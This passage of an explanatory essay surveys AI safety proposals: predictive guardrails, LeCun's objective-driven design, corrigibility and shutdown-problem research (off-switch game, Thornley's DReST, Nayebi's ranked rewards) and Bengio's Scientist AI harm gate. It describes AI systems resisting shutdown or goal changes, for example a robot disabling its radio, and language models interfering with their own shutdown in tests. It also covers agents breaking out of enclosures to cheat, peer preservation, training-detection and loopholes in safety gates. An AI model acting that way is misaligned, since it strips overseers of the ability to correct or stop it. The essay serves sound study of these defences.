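*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for SafePred, which flagged between 14.7 and 37.5 per cent of unsafe runs on four other benchmarks. A guardrail that flags so few unsafe runs is hard to rely on, although the two tests measure different things, since Chen and colleagues let the agent respond to the warnings.

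DreamGuard replaces the written predictions with a compact latent state and takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with seven seconds or more for SafePred. It blocks an action if the immediate danger is high and puts it on hold if smaller signs of risk have built up, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link. Lin and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on safe runs from the benchmark that supplied DreamGuard's training data. On that benchmark, it flagged 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs and 3.7 per cent of safe ones. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it flagged 76.9 per cent of unsafe runs and 29.4 per cent of safe ones.

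Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether the predictions themselves produce the gains. They ran four language models with no prediction, with a prediction tool that the agent could choose to consult, and with a gate that checked actions before execution and sent risky ones back for revision. The table gives the results without prediction and then with the gate. Digital tasks are scored out of 100, and the household column shows the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

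| Agent | Following the rules, digital tasks | Completing digital tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate helped all four agents follow rules on digital tasks, but it raised safe success in simulated households for only one of them. It also multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 6.3 on the digital tasks and 3.2 on the household ones. The optional tool helped less, and two of the four agents followed the digital rules less well with it than with no predictions. In one run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published without checking further.

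Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B. When they kept the gate's verdicts but replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the rule-following score rose by another 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, so that the gate blocked what looked safe and admitted what looked risky, rule-following reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so the rule-following score means little without the completion score, and a rise in rule-following is weak evidence that the guardrail predicted anything correctly.

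The researchers also replaced the forecasts with results from actually running each action in a separate copy of the environment, but the rule-following score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Each check covered only one action, and some violations came from what the agent did next.

### What this means for LeCun's guardrails

LeCun has not specified a mechanism for his guardrails, but a barrier function could enforce his rule against swinging a kitchen knife near people. Such filters have limits. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot handing someone a knife can satisfy every limit on speed and distance and still be dangerous, depending on who is reaching for it. They argue for separate layers, one to screen plans for what they mean in context and another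 to check each motor command.

LeCun's design puts the guardrails in the cost module, which shares a perception system with the planner. The maze results count against this arrangement, because adding safety labels to the shared network hardly helped, while using a separate encoder did help. A filter outside the planner would also check actions taken in LeCun's reactive mode, which bypass the cost function.

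Hard constraints and a dependable backup could guarantee that an objective-driven system never starts a plan that it predicts will break a limit. This guarantee is useful, and a penalty does not provide it. But it is much weaker than a guarantee that no limit will be broken, because the predictions come from trained networks, which can be wrong.

Learned filters extend guardrails to harms that people can recognise but not write down. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show a robot, while it is running, a picture of an outcome to avoid. That could work for spilled soup, and perhaps for a patient who looks distressed. It is hard to see how it would work for "submission to humans", because a photograph of a robot standing still looks the same whether somebody told it to stop or to move.

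## Changing the system's goal and switching it off

Whether a robot obeys a stop order depends on how it responds when people change its instructions. In LeCun's design, people can change them only through the configurator, which sets up the other modules for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes this job as "executive control". If a nurse wants the tray taken to another bed, the configurator has to change the task term. It gets its inputs from the other modules, so her order would presumably reach it through perception. The design does not specify what would make the configurator follow her order and ignore a visitor's.

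Even if the configurator always obeyed the nurse, the planner could predict a change of goal and would score it by the current objective. Suppose the robot is again six metres from the patient's door, with the same task term, and the planner looks five steps ahead. The world model predicts that the ward desk will radio a new destination after the first step. If the robot accepts the order, its distances from the old door are 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres, a total of 40 points. If it spends the first step switching off its radio, the distances are 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0, a total of 12. The planner picks the lower total, so the robot switches off its radio.

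As with the off switch, this danger arises only when the world model can predict that people will intervene, which the JEPA models tested so far cannot do.

Engineers could have the planner score everything after the change by the new objective. The robot would then compare the two tasks. Switching off the radio still gives a lower total if the new bed is far away, but if the bed is very close, the robot can lower its total by getting the desk to send the order.

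### Why a shutdown button is hard to add

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed this problem for agents that maximise utility, which is cost with the sign reversed. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new agents. Instrumental convergence gives an agent with almost any goal a reason to resist correction.

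To make the problem precise, they considered an agent with a shutdown button. One utility function, U_N, rewards its normal work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. They wanted to combine the two so that the agent would:

1. shut down when someone presses the button
2. not try to prevent the press
3. not try to cause the press
4. build other agents only if those also obey the button
5. otherwise do its normal work.

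Simply switching from U_N to U_S at the press fails. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent has a reason to block the button. If it is worth too much, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction term, based on a proposal by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, that makes both outcomes equally valuable. After the agent's first action a, its utility is

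$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if someone presses}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid \text{no press},a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid \text{press},a]$$

With this correction, the agent will not give up any value from its normal work to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down after a press, because f depends only on what the agent did beforehand.

But the correction also compensates the agent for shutting down badly. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If the machines don't respond to the button, U_S falls sharply when it is pressed, but f rises by the same amount. The agent therefore won't spend even a second making the machines respond, which breaks the fourth condition.

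The formula also values every action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Only watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula values building the arm at 10. The agent therefore builds it, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people press the button.

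Soares and colleagues also doubted that engineers could fix a badly motivated agent by adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The same objection would apply to a guardrail against resisting shutdown if the rest of the objective still rewarded resistance.

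Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, made more progress with a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of modelled worlds, but hostile worlds may contain forces strong enough to break it.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

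Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

$$0.6\times10(1-e)-0.4\times10e=6-10e$$

This is more than 2 only if e is below 40 per cent. If the robot is 95 per cent confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if the person errs less than 5 per cent of the time. With equal stakes, a robot that favours acting defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it thinks it is.

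LeCun's planner treats its cost function as certain, which reduces the limit to zero. A request to stop could still change its plan by giving the world model information about a hazard. If the nurse shouts "stop", the model might predict a wet floor that the cameras missed. But the planner cannot use the request as evidence that its cost function is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, a robot that is unsure whether its action is good does best by waiting. The person's decision gives it useful information. For a fallible person, they assumed that the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

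$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A steeper slope means the person's choices depend more on whether the action is good, which makes waiting more attractive.

Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be a bad idea. Making the robot permanently unsure does not solve the problem either, because in their simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version in which the person first communicates some preferences and the robot learns from them. If the person is fallible, the robot leaves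 the off switch enabled only if it is still uncertain after learning.

### Assistance games

An assistance game extends this idea to a series of actions. The person and the robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible goal, and updates it by watching what the person does.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, made the case for this approach in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that it is a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people cannot write down everything they care about. A robot that treats its objective as unknown has a reason to ask before doing something drastic. It also has a reason to distinguish being switched off by a person from being shut down by lightning, since only the person's choice is evidence about the goal.

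This solves the radio problem if the robot models people correctly. Its objective is always to do what the nurse wants, and a new destination is evidence about that. Switching off the radio would deprive it of that evidence.

A bad prior can undo this. Suppose every goal in the robot's prior includes bringing the patient lunch, and the goals differ only in how much speed and quiet matter. The patient is due for surgery and must not eat, so the nurse presses stop. The robot is certain that delivering the tray is good, so it can explain the press only as a mistake. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015, using the example of an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if they tried to switch it off to keep it from drugging them.

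Eliezer Yudkowsky, another co-author of the 2015 paper, called a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. As the robot learns, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. In the example above, a robot that was 99.9 per cent confident would defer only to someone who errs less than once in a thousand decisions. This does little harm if the robot is right, but a robot with a bad prior can become just as confident in the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn the goal might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

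The person may also see less than the robot does. If the nurse can't see round a corner and has to guess whether the route is safe, her error rate is 50 per cent, above the 40 per cent limit, so the robot goes ahead. Giving the nurse better information would help, but a capable system will often know things that its supervisors don't.

Earlier studies of assistance games mostly involved only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a Minecraft building task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which the human player can see the target structure and the assistant cannot. The assistant uses tree search, guided by a network that predicts rewards and the human's next actions. Working with a simulated human trained to imitate real players, the assistant built 27 per cent of the target structure, while the human took 158 actions. It was more effective than an assistant trained with a carefully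 tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that does not plan.

The result is encouraging for objective-driven AI because it shows that a planner can be useful without a fixed goal. But the experiment measured how much the assistant helped with building, not whether it would obey a stop order that it considered mistaken.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which every act includes an instruction to shut down or continue. It connects uncertainty about human goals with letting an agent lack a preference between some outcomes, and with ranking objectives so that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one.

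In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025), a philosopher at MIT, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation, ending when it shuts down. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. The lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths is meant to make agents accept shutdown even if their other goals are wrong.

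Thornley compares this lack of preference to a choice between ice cream flavors. Someone may pick at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single set of utility numbers can represent these choices. The agent's lack of preference is stronger, because no improvement to a longer trajectory can make the agent prefer it to a shorter one.

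Consider an agent that wants only paperclips and can pay one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each length of time it might run. Resisting produces one fewer paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows shutdown.

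The argument from missing preferences to this behaviour has four steps:

1. Training removes preferences between trajectories of different lengths.
2. A competent agent is never certain when it will shut down, so its real choices are between gambles that include the same possible lengths.
3. An agent with no preference between outcomes won't pay to change their odds.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always uses time or resources that the agent could spend on its goals.

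Thornley proves that the conclusion follows from precise versions of these steps. Experiments are needed to show whether training achieves the first step. The other three are assumptions about competent agents and the situations they face.

The agent must also be able to invest, so Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up the expected value for each possible length of time before shutdown, without weighting the lengths by their probability. Suppose it can earn a user one dollar now, or nothing now and three dollars later if it is still running. Earning now gives one dollar whether shutdown comes early or late, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Investing gives nothing if shutdown comes early and three dollars if it comes late, for a total of 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

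The fourth assumption sometimes fails. An agent might accidentally build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut it down. A harder case is an agent that would take surviving after resistance as evidence of its own power, and so would expect to make ten paperclips if it survived. Resisting is then worse at the short length but better at the long one. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 under Neutrality+ and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very weak resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a token effort that hardly changes its chance of survival. This is plausible, but it depends on how the agent interprets the evidence. The problem has the same cause as in the arm and coin example, since both agents value an action by what would follow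 if they kept running.

Thornley also argues that exact copies of the agent would accept shutdown, and that building agents that don't accept it would take noticeable effort. Both points make the failure on the building site less likely but do not rule it out.

In LeCun's architecture, engineers could in principle write Neutrality+ directly into the planner. The planner would predict the cost for each possible shutdown time and add up these costs without weighting them. It would then have the missing preference by design, but it would still depend on the world model's predictions about each shutdown time.

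### Training the preference away

For agents without such a planner, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called DReST, which encourages variety in trajectory length. The agent plays the same task repeatedly without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at the chosen length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first round's length in the second round earns about 95 per cent of the usual reward, and switching to the other length earns 105 per cent. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

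Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tried this on simple agents in one small grid in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. On a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split between two lengths), the DReST agents scored about 0.75 and ordinary agents scored 0. DReST agents trained with PPO collected 74 per cent of the coins available at the length they chose, compared with 67 per cent for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice reduced overfitting.

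A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted in June 2026, tested language models on a harder case. In one example, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60 per cent chance of early shutdown with a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of late shutdown with a score of 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but both scores then fall by one. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an agent that simply maximised expected score would interfere with the shutdown, while an agent of Thornley's kind would not.

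Although the training prompts contained no such gambles, DReST training cut the average probability of interfering from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. For both models, the share of prompts on which interfering was the more likely choice fell from more than half to at most about one per cent. The training seems to teach something more general than random choice, but a system that interferes with its own shutdown 23 per cent of the time is not safe to rely on. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to change its shutdown time even when doing so improved the score at every length.

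### Is the price worth paying?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that this approach may sacrifice too much performance to solve a problem that nobody has shown to be severe. In one of Thorstad's grids, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, while Thornley's agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. Thornley expects agents to be useful in practice because Neutrality+ lets them invest, but they would still refuse to give anything up for a longer run, even when the user wanted one. If the definition of shutdown includes breakdowns, such a tray robot would not use a step to avoid breaking down.

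Thorstad also objects that Thornley's earlier theorem on why agents resist shutdown doesn't account for the effect of asking them to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down can convince an agent that continuing would be harmful, or the agent may comply because it cares about respecting people's wishes. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that shutdown would be difficult even when an agent's actions threaten an existential catastrophe. He argues that agents can fall well short of perfect alignment and still stop when people urgently warn them of such a catastrophe.

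This is a good objection to treating resistance as inevitable, but it gives LeCun's design little support. The dog obeys because it has learned to care about the command. A planner with a fixed cost function would need a term for obedience, which LeCun calls "submission to humans", and nobody has specified that term. Assistance games give the robot a reason to obey, but only while it remains uncertain and its prior is good. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2025 that even an uncertain agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn people's real preferences.

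### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, puts obedience into the objective explicitly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the usual single reward with five separate ones, in order of priority:

1. deferring to people
2. preserving their access to the off switch
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact on the surroundings, measured partly by how much the agent changes what it could achieve later
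5. doing the task, with a limit on the total reward.

Large gaps between the weights enforce the ranking. As with the collision penalty, the gaps must be large enough to account for small risks. If the system could earn all 100 points available for the task by accepting a 0.1 per cent chance of disobeying an order, the penalty for disobedience must exceed 100,000 points to deter it. The task reward must also be capped, because otherwise the reward for a large enough task could exceed any fixed penalty.

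Nayebi proves that an agent with these rewards is corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game where the players cannot see everything. A further theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create new agents, a case that Soares and colleagues' utility function could not handle. It shows that if each reward is a trained network with mean-squared error ε and the planner falls short of the best plan by ε, the probability of violating a safety property stays below a calculated bound and the agent still provides a net benefit to people.

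Of these proposals, this one most closely matches LeCun's architecture, because engineers could install the five rewards as separate terms in the cost module. It makes "submission to humans" an explicit part of the objective and includes a theorem about its effects. Engineers would still need to show that the deference network measures deference. A small average error on test cases is not enough, because the planner may exploit the remaining errors.

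The guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the agent. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after a hack, though it is still possible to check a limited number of steps.

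## Using a predictor without goals to judge an agent's plans

LeCun, Russell and Nayebi all give an AI system an objective and then look for ways to make it safe. Yoshua Bengio thinks the pursuit of goals is itself the hazard, so he would leave goals out of the component that people have to trust and have it only explain and predict. When an agent such as the hospital robot proposed a plan, this predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and a gate would block the plan if the chance was too high.

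### Why Bengio blames goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most escapes. Their design keeps the intelligence but removes goal-directedness and limits the system's actions to stating probabilities.

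A system can make predictions without having a preference. A program that learns to label images as accurately as possible favours no outcome, but it does have a preference if its developers count mistakes on one label twice as heavily.

Bengio argues that today's training methods give AI systems goals that nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate human text may also pick up human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests this may explain peer preservation, in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems even though this doesn't help the user. Developers then reward answers that people like. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this trains a model to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, which leads to flattery and other unintended goals.

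LeCun said the agents in the 2026 incidents had done exactly what people asked. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". The two descriptions are partly compatible. An agent that breaks out of its enclosure to cheat on a test is pursuing the task it was given, but nobody gave it the subgoal of breaking out.

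### Theories, probabilities and a gate

Bengio and his co-authors call their 2025 proposal Scientist AI. It works in three steps:

1. A world model generates theories that explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior (its weight before any data) times the probability it gave to the data. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior.
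2. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories.
3. A gate blocks an agent's action if the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold.

If wᵢ is the weight of theory i, the probability of harm H from action x is

$$P(H\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(H\mid x)$$

The theories can also cover different readings of a safety rule. For example, "Do not disturb the patients" might forbid only noise, or it might also forbid moving their belongings. The gate estimates the probability that a plan breaks the rule under at least one plausible reading.

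Averaging over theories is meant to reduce model exploitation. Ordinary training can settle on one of several theories that fit the data equally well, and a planner may then find what Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures", which exist only in that theory. If another theory fits just as well and predicts a collision, the average includes that prediction. This helps only if the world model has generated the second theory, and no search can guarantee finding every good theory.

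Nobody can average over all theories exactly, so the proposal trains a neural network to approximate the result, partly on examples that the world model generates. The proposal compares this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. More computing power should bring the network closer to the one correct probability for each question, but it can make an agent better at pursuing a bad goal.

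*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further. Its Predictor serves as the inference machine, and a second network, the Explainer, suggests hidden causes for the Predictor to evaluate. Before training, a process called contextualisation labels each record as a fact, such as a measurement, or a claim that somebody made. For example, the training data would record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth accelerates upward, and the Predictor would have to infer whether that is true. Most of the data would be claims of unknown truth, although The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the model as built on demonstrably true and false statements.

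The newer gate compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from holding back. If acting carries a 2 per cent risk, it doubles the odds of harm when holding back carries a 1 per cent risk, but multiplies them by about 200 when holding back carries a 0.01 per cent risk. The comparison matters when holding back can also cause harm, such as when a robot would block a doorway by stopping.

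### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

Averaging predictions across theories can hide a high probability of harm predicted by an unlikely one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether a gate could limit the true probability of harm when the true theory is unknown. They propose using the harm estimate from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

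List the theories from the highest weight to the lowest, and choose a caution setting α between 0 and 1. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all theories down to and including it. Call the set of kept theories K. Let p\* be the prior of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that people will accept. If α is less than δp\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

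$$P_{\text{true}}(H\mid x)\le\max_{i\in K}P_i(H\mid x)$$

at every time and for every action.

The proof relies on the fact that data rarely push the true theory's weight far below its prior. The prior of the true theory divided by its current weight starts at 1, and its expected value never rises as data arrive. The chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's weight stays above δp\*, which is more than α. Because the running total of the weights never exceeds 1, this is enough to keep the true theory in K. The most pessimistic theory in K therefore predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

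Suppose the hospital robot wants to pass a parked linen trolley at full speed, and the gate blocks any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone. The gate has three theories:

| Theory | Current weight | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A: nobody is ever behind parked trolleys | 80% | 0.01% |
| B: staff sometimes stand behind them | 15% | 0.5% |
| C: children play behind them | 5% | 10% |

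The average risk is 0.58 per cent, so a gate that used the average would let the robot pass. The cautious gate's decision depends on α. Theory B has 15 of the first 95 points of weight, a ratio of 0.16, and theory C has 5 of 100, a ratio of 0.05. If the three theories started with equal priors, the results are:

| Caution setting α | Theories kept | Highest risk | Decision | Bound holds with probability of at least |
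|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.01% | Allow | 40% |
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.5% | Allow | 70% |
| 0.04 | A, B, C | 10% | Block | 88% |

A lower α makes the gate more cautious. New evidence can also change the decision. If further observation changed the weights to 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the gate would drop theory C even at α = 0.04 and let the robot pass.

For 99 per cent confidence, α would have to be below 0.0033. With a million equally likely theories instead of three, α would have to be below one in a hundred million, and the gate would have to check plans against theories with almost no support. If the true theory has a prior of zero, perhaps because no theory in the list allows for a child behind a trolley, the guarantee no longer holds.

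Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler bound for data drawn independently from one fixed source. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm never underestimates the true risk. Theory C has the largest product in the example, so this gate would block the plan. But the theorem does not give how much data is needed, and a robot's observations are not independent, because each depends on where the robot has just gone.

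The researchers tested their gates in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten actions at each of up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The gate had to learn which of 1,024 possible rules set the rewards. Over 10,000 runs per setting, very low values of α made the gate reject almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α near 1, the gate rarely intervened and the agent often died. Middle values did about as well as the simple average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Even a gate given the true rule allowed many deaths when its limit was 10 per cent per action, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

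### Could the predictor acquire goals?

An AI that only answers questions still affects the world through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) models a pessimistic case in which the AI wants to escape and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. One of the paper's two remedies limits the AI to a list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. A gate that outputs only a risk score comes close to this, but a falsely low score could still let a dangerous plan through.

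Bengio's main reply is that training should never give the predictor an incentive to influence events. A system rewarded for its long-run accuracy could earn more reward by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues therefore require "consequence-invariant" training, which uses a fixed dataset and never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. Later outcomes may be used only as records in the dataset for a new training run. This is a strict rule for a company to follow, because even keeping the version that performed best in use would break it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions.

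Some forecasts also make themselves true. For example, publishing a forecast that a bank will fail could cause a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that it will survive could also prove accurate. The predictor's choice between the two would then decide the outcome. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors proposed asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. In the 2026 design, separate code chooses among such forecasts using written criteria that people can audit.

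The network might still develop a hidden goal by accident. The 2026 paper proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

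The researchers argue that R is small because serious harm would take many false assurances that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove either. R is very hard to measure because almost no random network forecasts as well as a trained one. C could be large if the mechanisms that make a network good at forecasting also tend to produce hidden goals. The researchers accept that a network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words, but argue that the network would still need a detectable pattern of errors to cause serious harm.

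People can also supply the goal that the predictor lacks. Someone could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve that goal, carry out the answers and report back the results. The 2025 proposal would have another copy of the predictor screen the questions and answers. According to the proposal, laws and treaties would be needed as well.

### Harm, caution and the agent behind the gate

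The gate requires a definition of harm. The 2024 bound treats harm as an event that either happens or does not, and leaves open how to collect data about it. Considering several readings of a rule helps when its wording is ambiguous. But contextualisation turns "torture is wrong" into a record that somebody said so, and Bengio and his co-authors do not claim that the Predictor would converge on the moral truth. The Predictor could estimate whether the robot will hit someone, but people would still have to decide which outcomes the gate should block.

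Records of harm can be wrong too. Suppose a bumper sensor logs a robot's collisions. While the sensor works, the data fit both the theory that harm means a collision and the theory that harm means a logged collision equally well. A cautious enough gate keeps both theories, so it can block a plan to disable the sensor, provided tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

Caution can make the system useless. The 2024 paper notes that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. It gives no limit on how much useful work the gate would block. It suggests learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. For a tray robot, a person could walk the route first, but demonstrating safe behaviour is harder when the task is to find something new.

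An agent behind a gate still pursues its goals, and its planner can exploit the gate's mistakes just as it exploits the world model's. To address this, the 2025 proposal calls for a gate that is at least as capable as the agent, widens its safety margin when its estimates are uncertain, and spends extra computation on suspicious cases. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem that an agent may learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

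The 2026 safety argument does not close this gap, because it covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not honest mistakes, hostile questions or the safety of agents built on top of it. Its guarantee is also limited to what can be foreseen from the data, so a perfectly honest Predictor could still miss the child. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. If an agent proposed a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent verification and operational controls would provide further protection.

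### What LawZero has published and what it plans

Bengio's organisation LawZero has so far published more theory than experimental results. LawZero announced the formal safety case on 2 July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). According to the announcement, the safety-case paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The paper reports no trained Predictor, and it gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm. The exploding-reward simulation dates from 2024, before LawZero existed, and tested the harm bound with theories simple enough to list.

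LawZero's research page includes an experiment on existing language models by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues. They disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, by switching some off or adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes switch signals off during training, so a model might use this ability to recognise that it is in training and behave differently. The result affects how far people can trust tests of language models, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

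LawZero has the money to try this. It started with 40 million dollars from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that the governments of Canada and Germany have since provided 300 million Canadian dollars. In July, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential to training and evaluating core components at scale.

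The 2025 plan was to start with a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing language model, and later train the full system from scratch so that it would not inherit human drives from imitating text. The 2026 paper still aims to train the full system from scratch, but suggests a cheaper early test. An existing model would be fine-tuned on contextualised data with the new training objective, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

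## What can be proved about the neural networks inside

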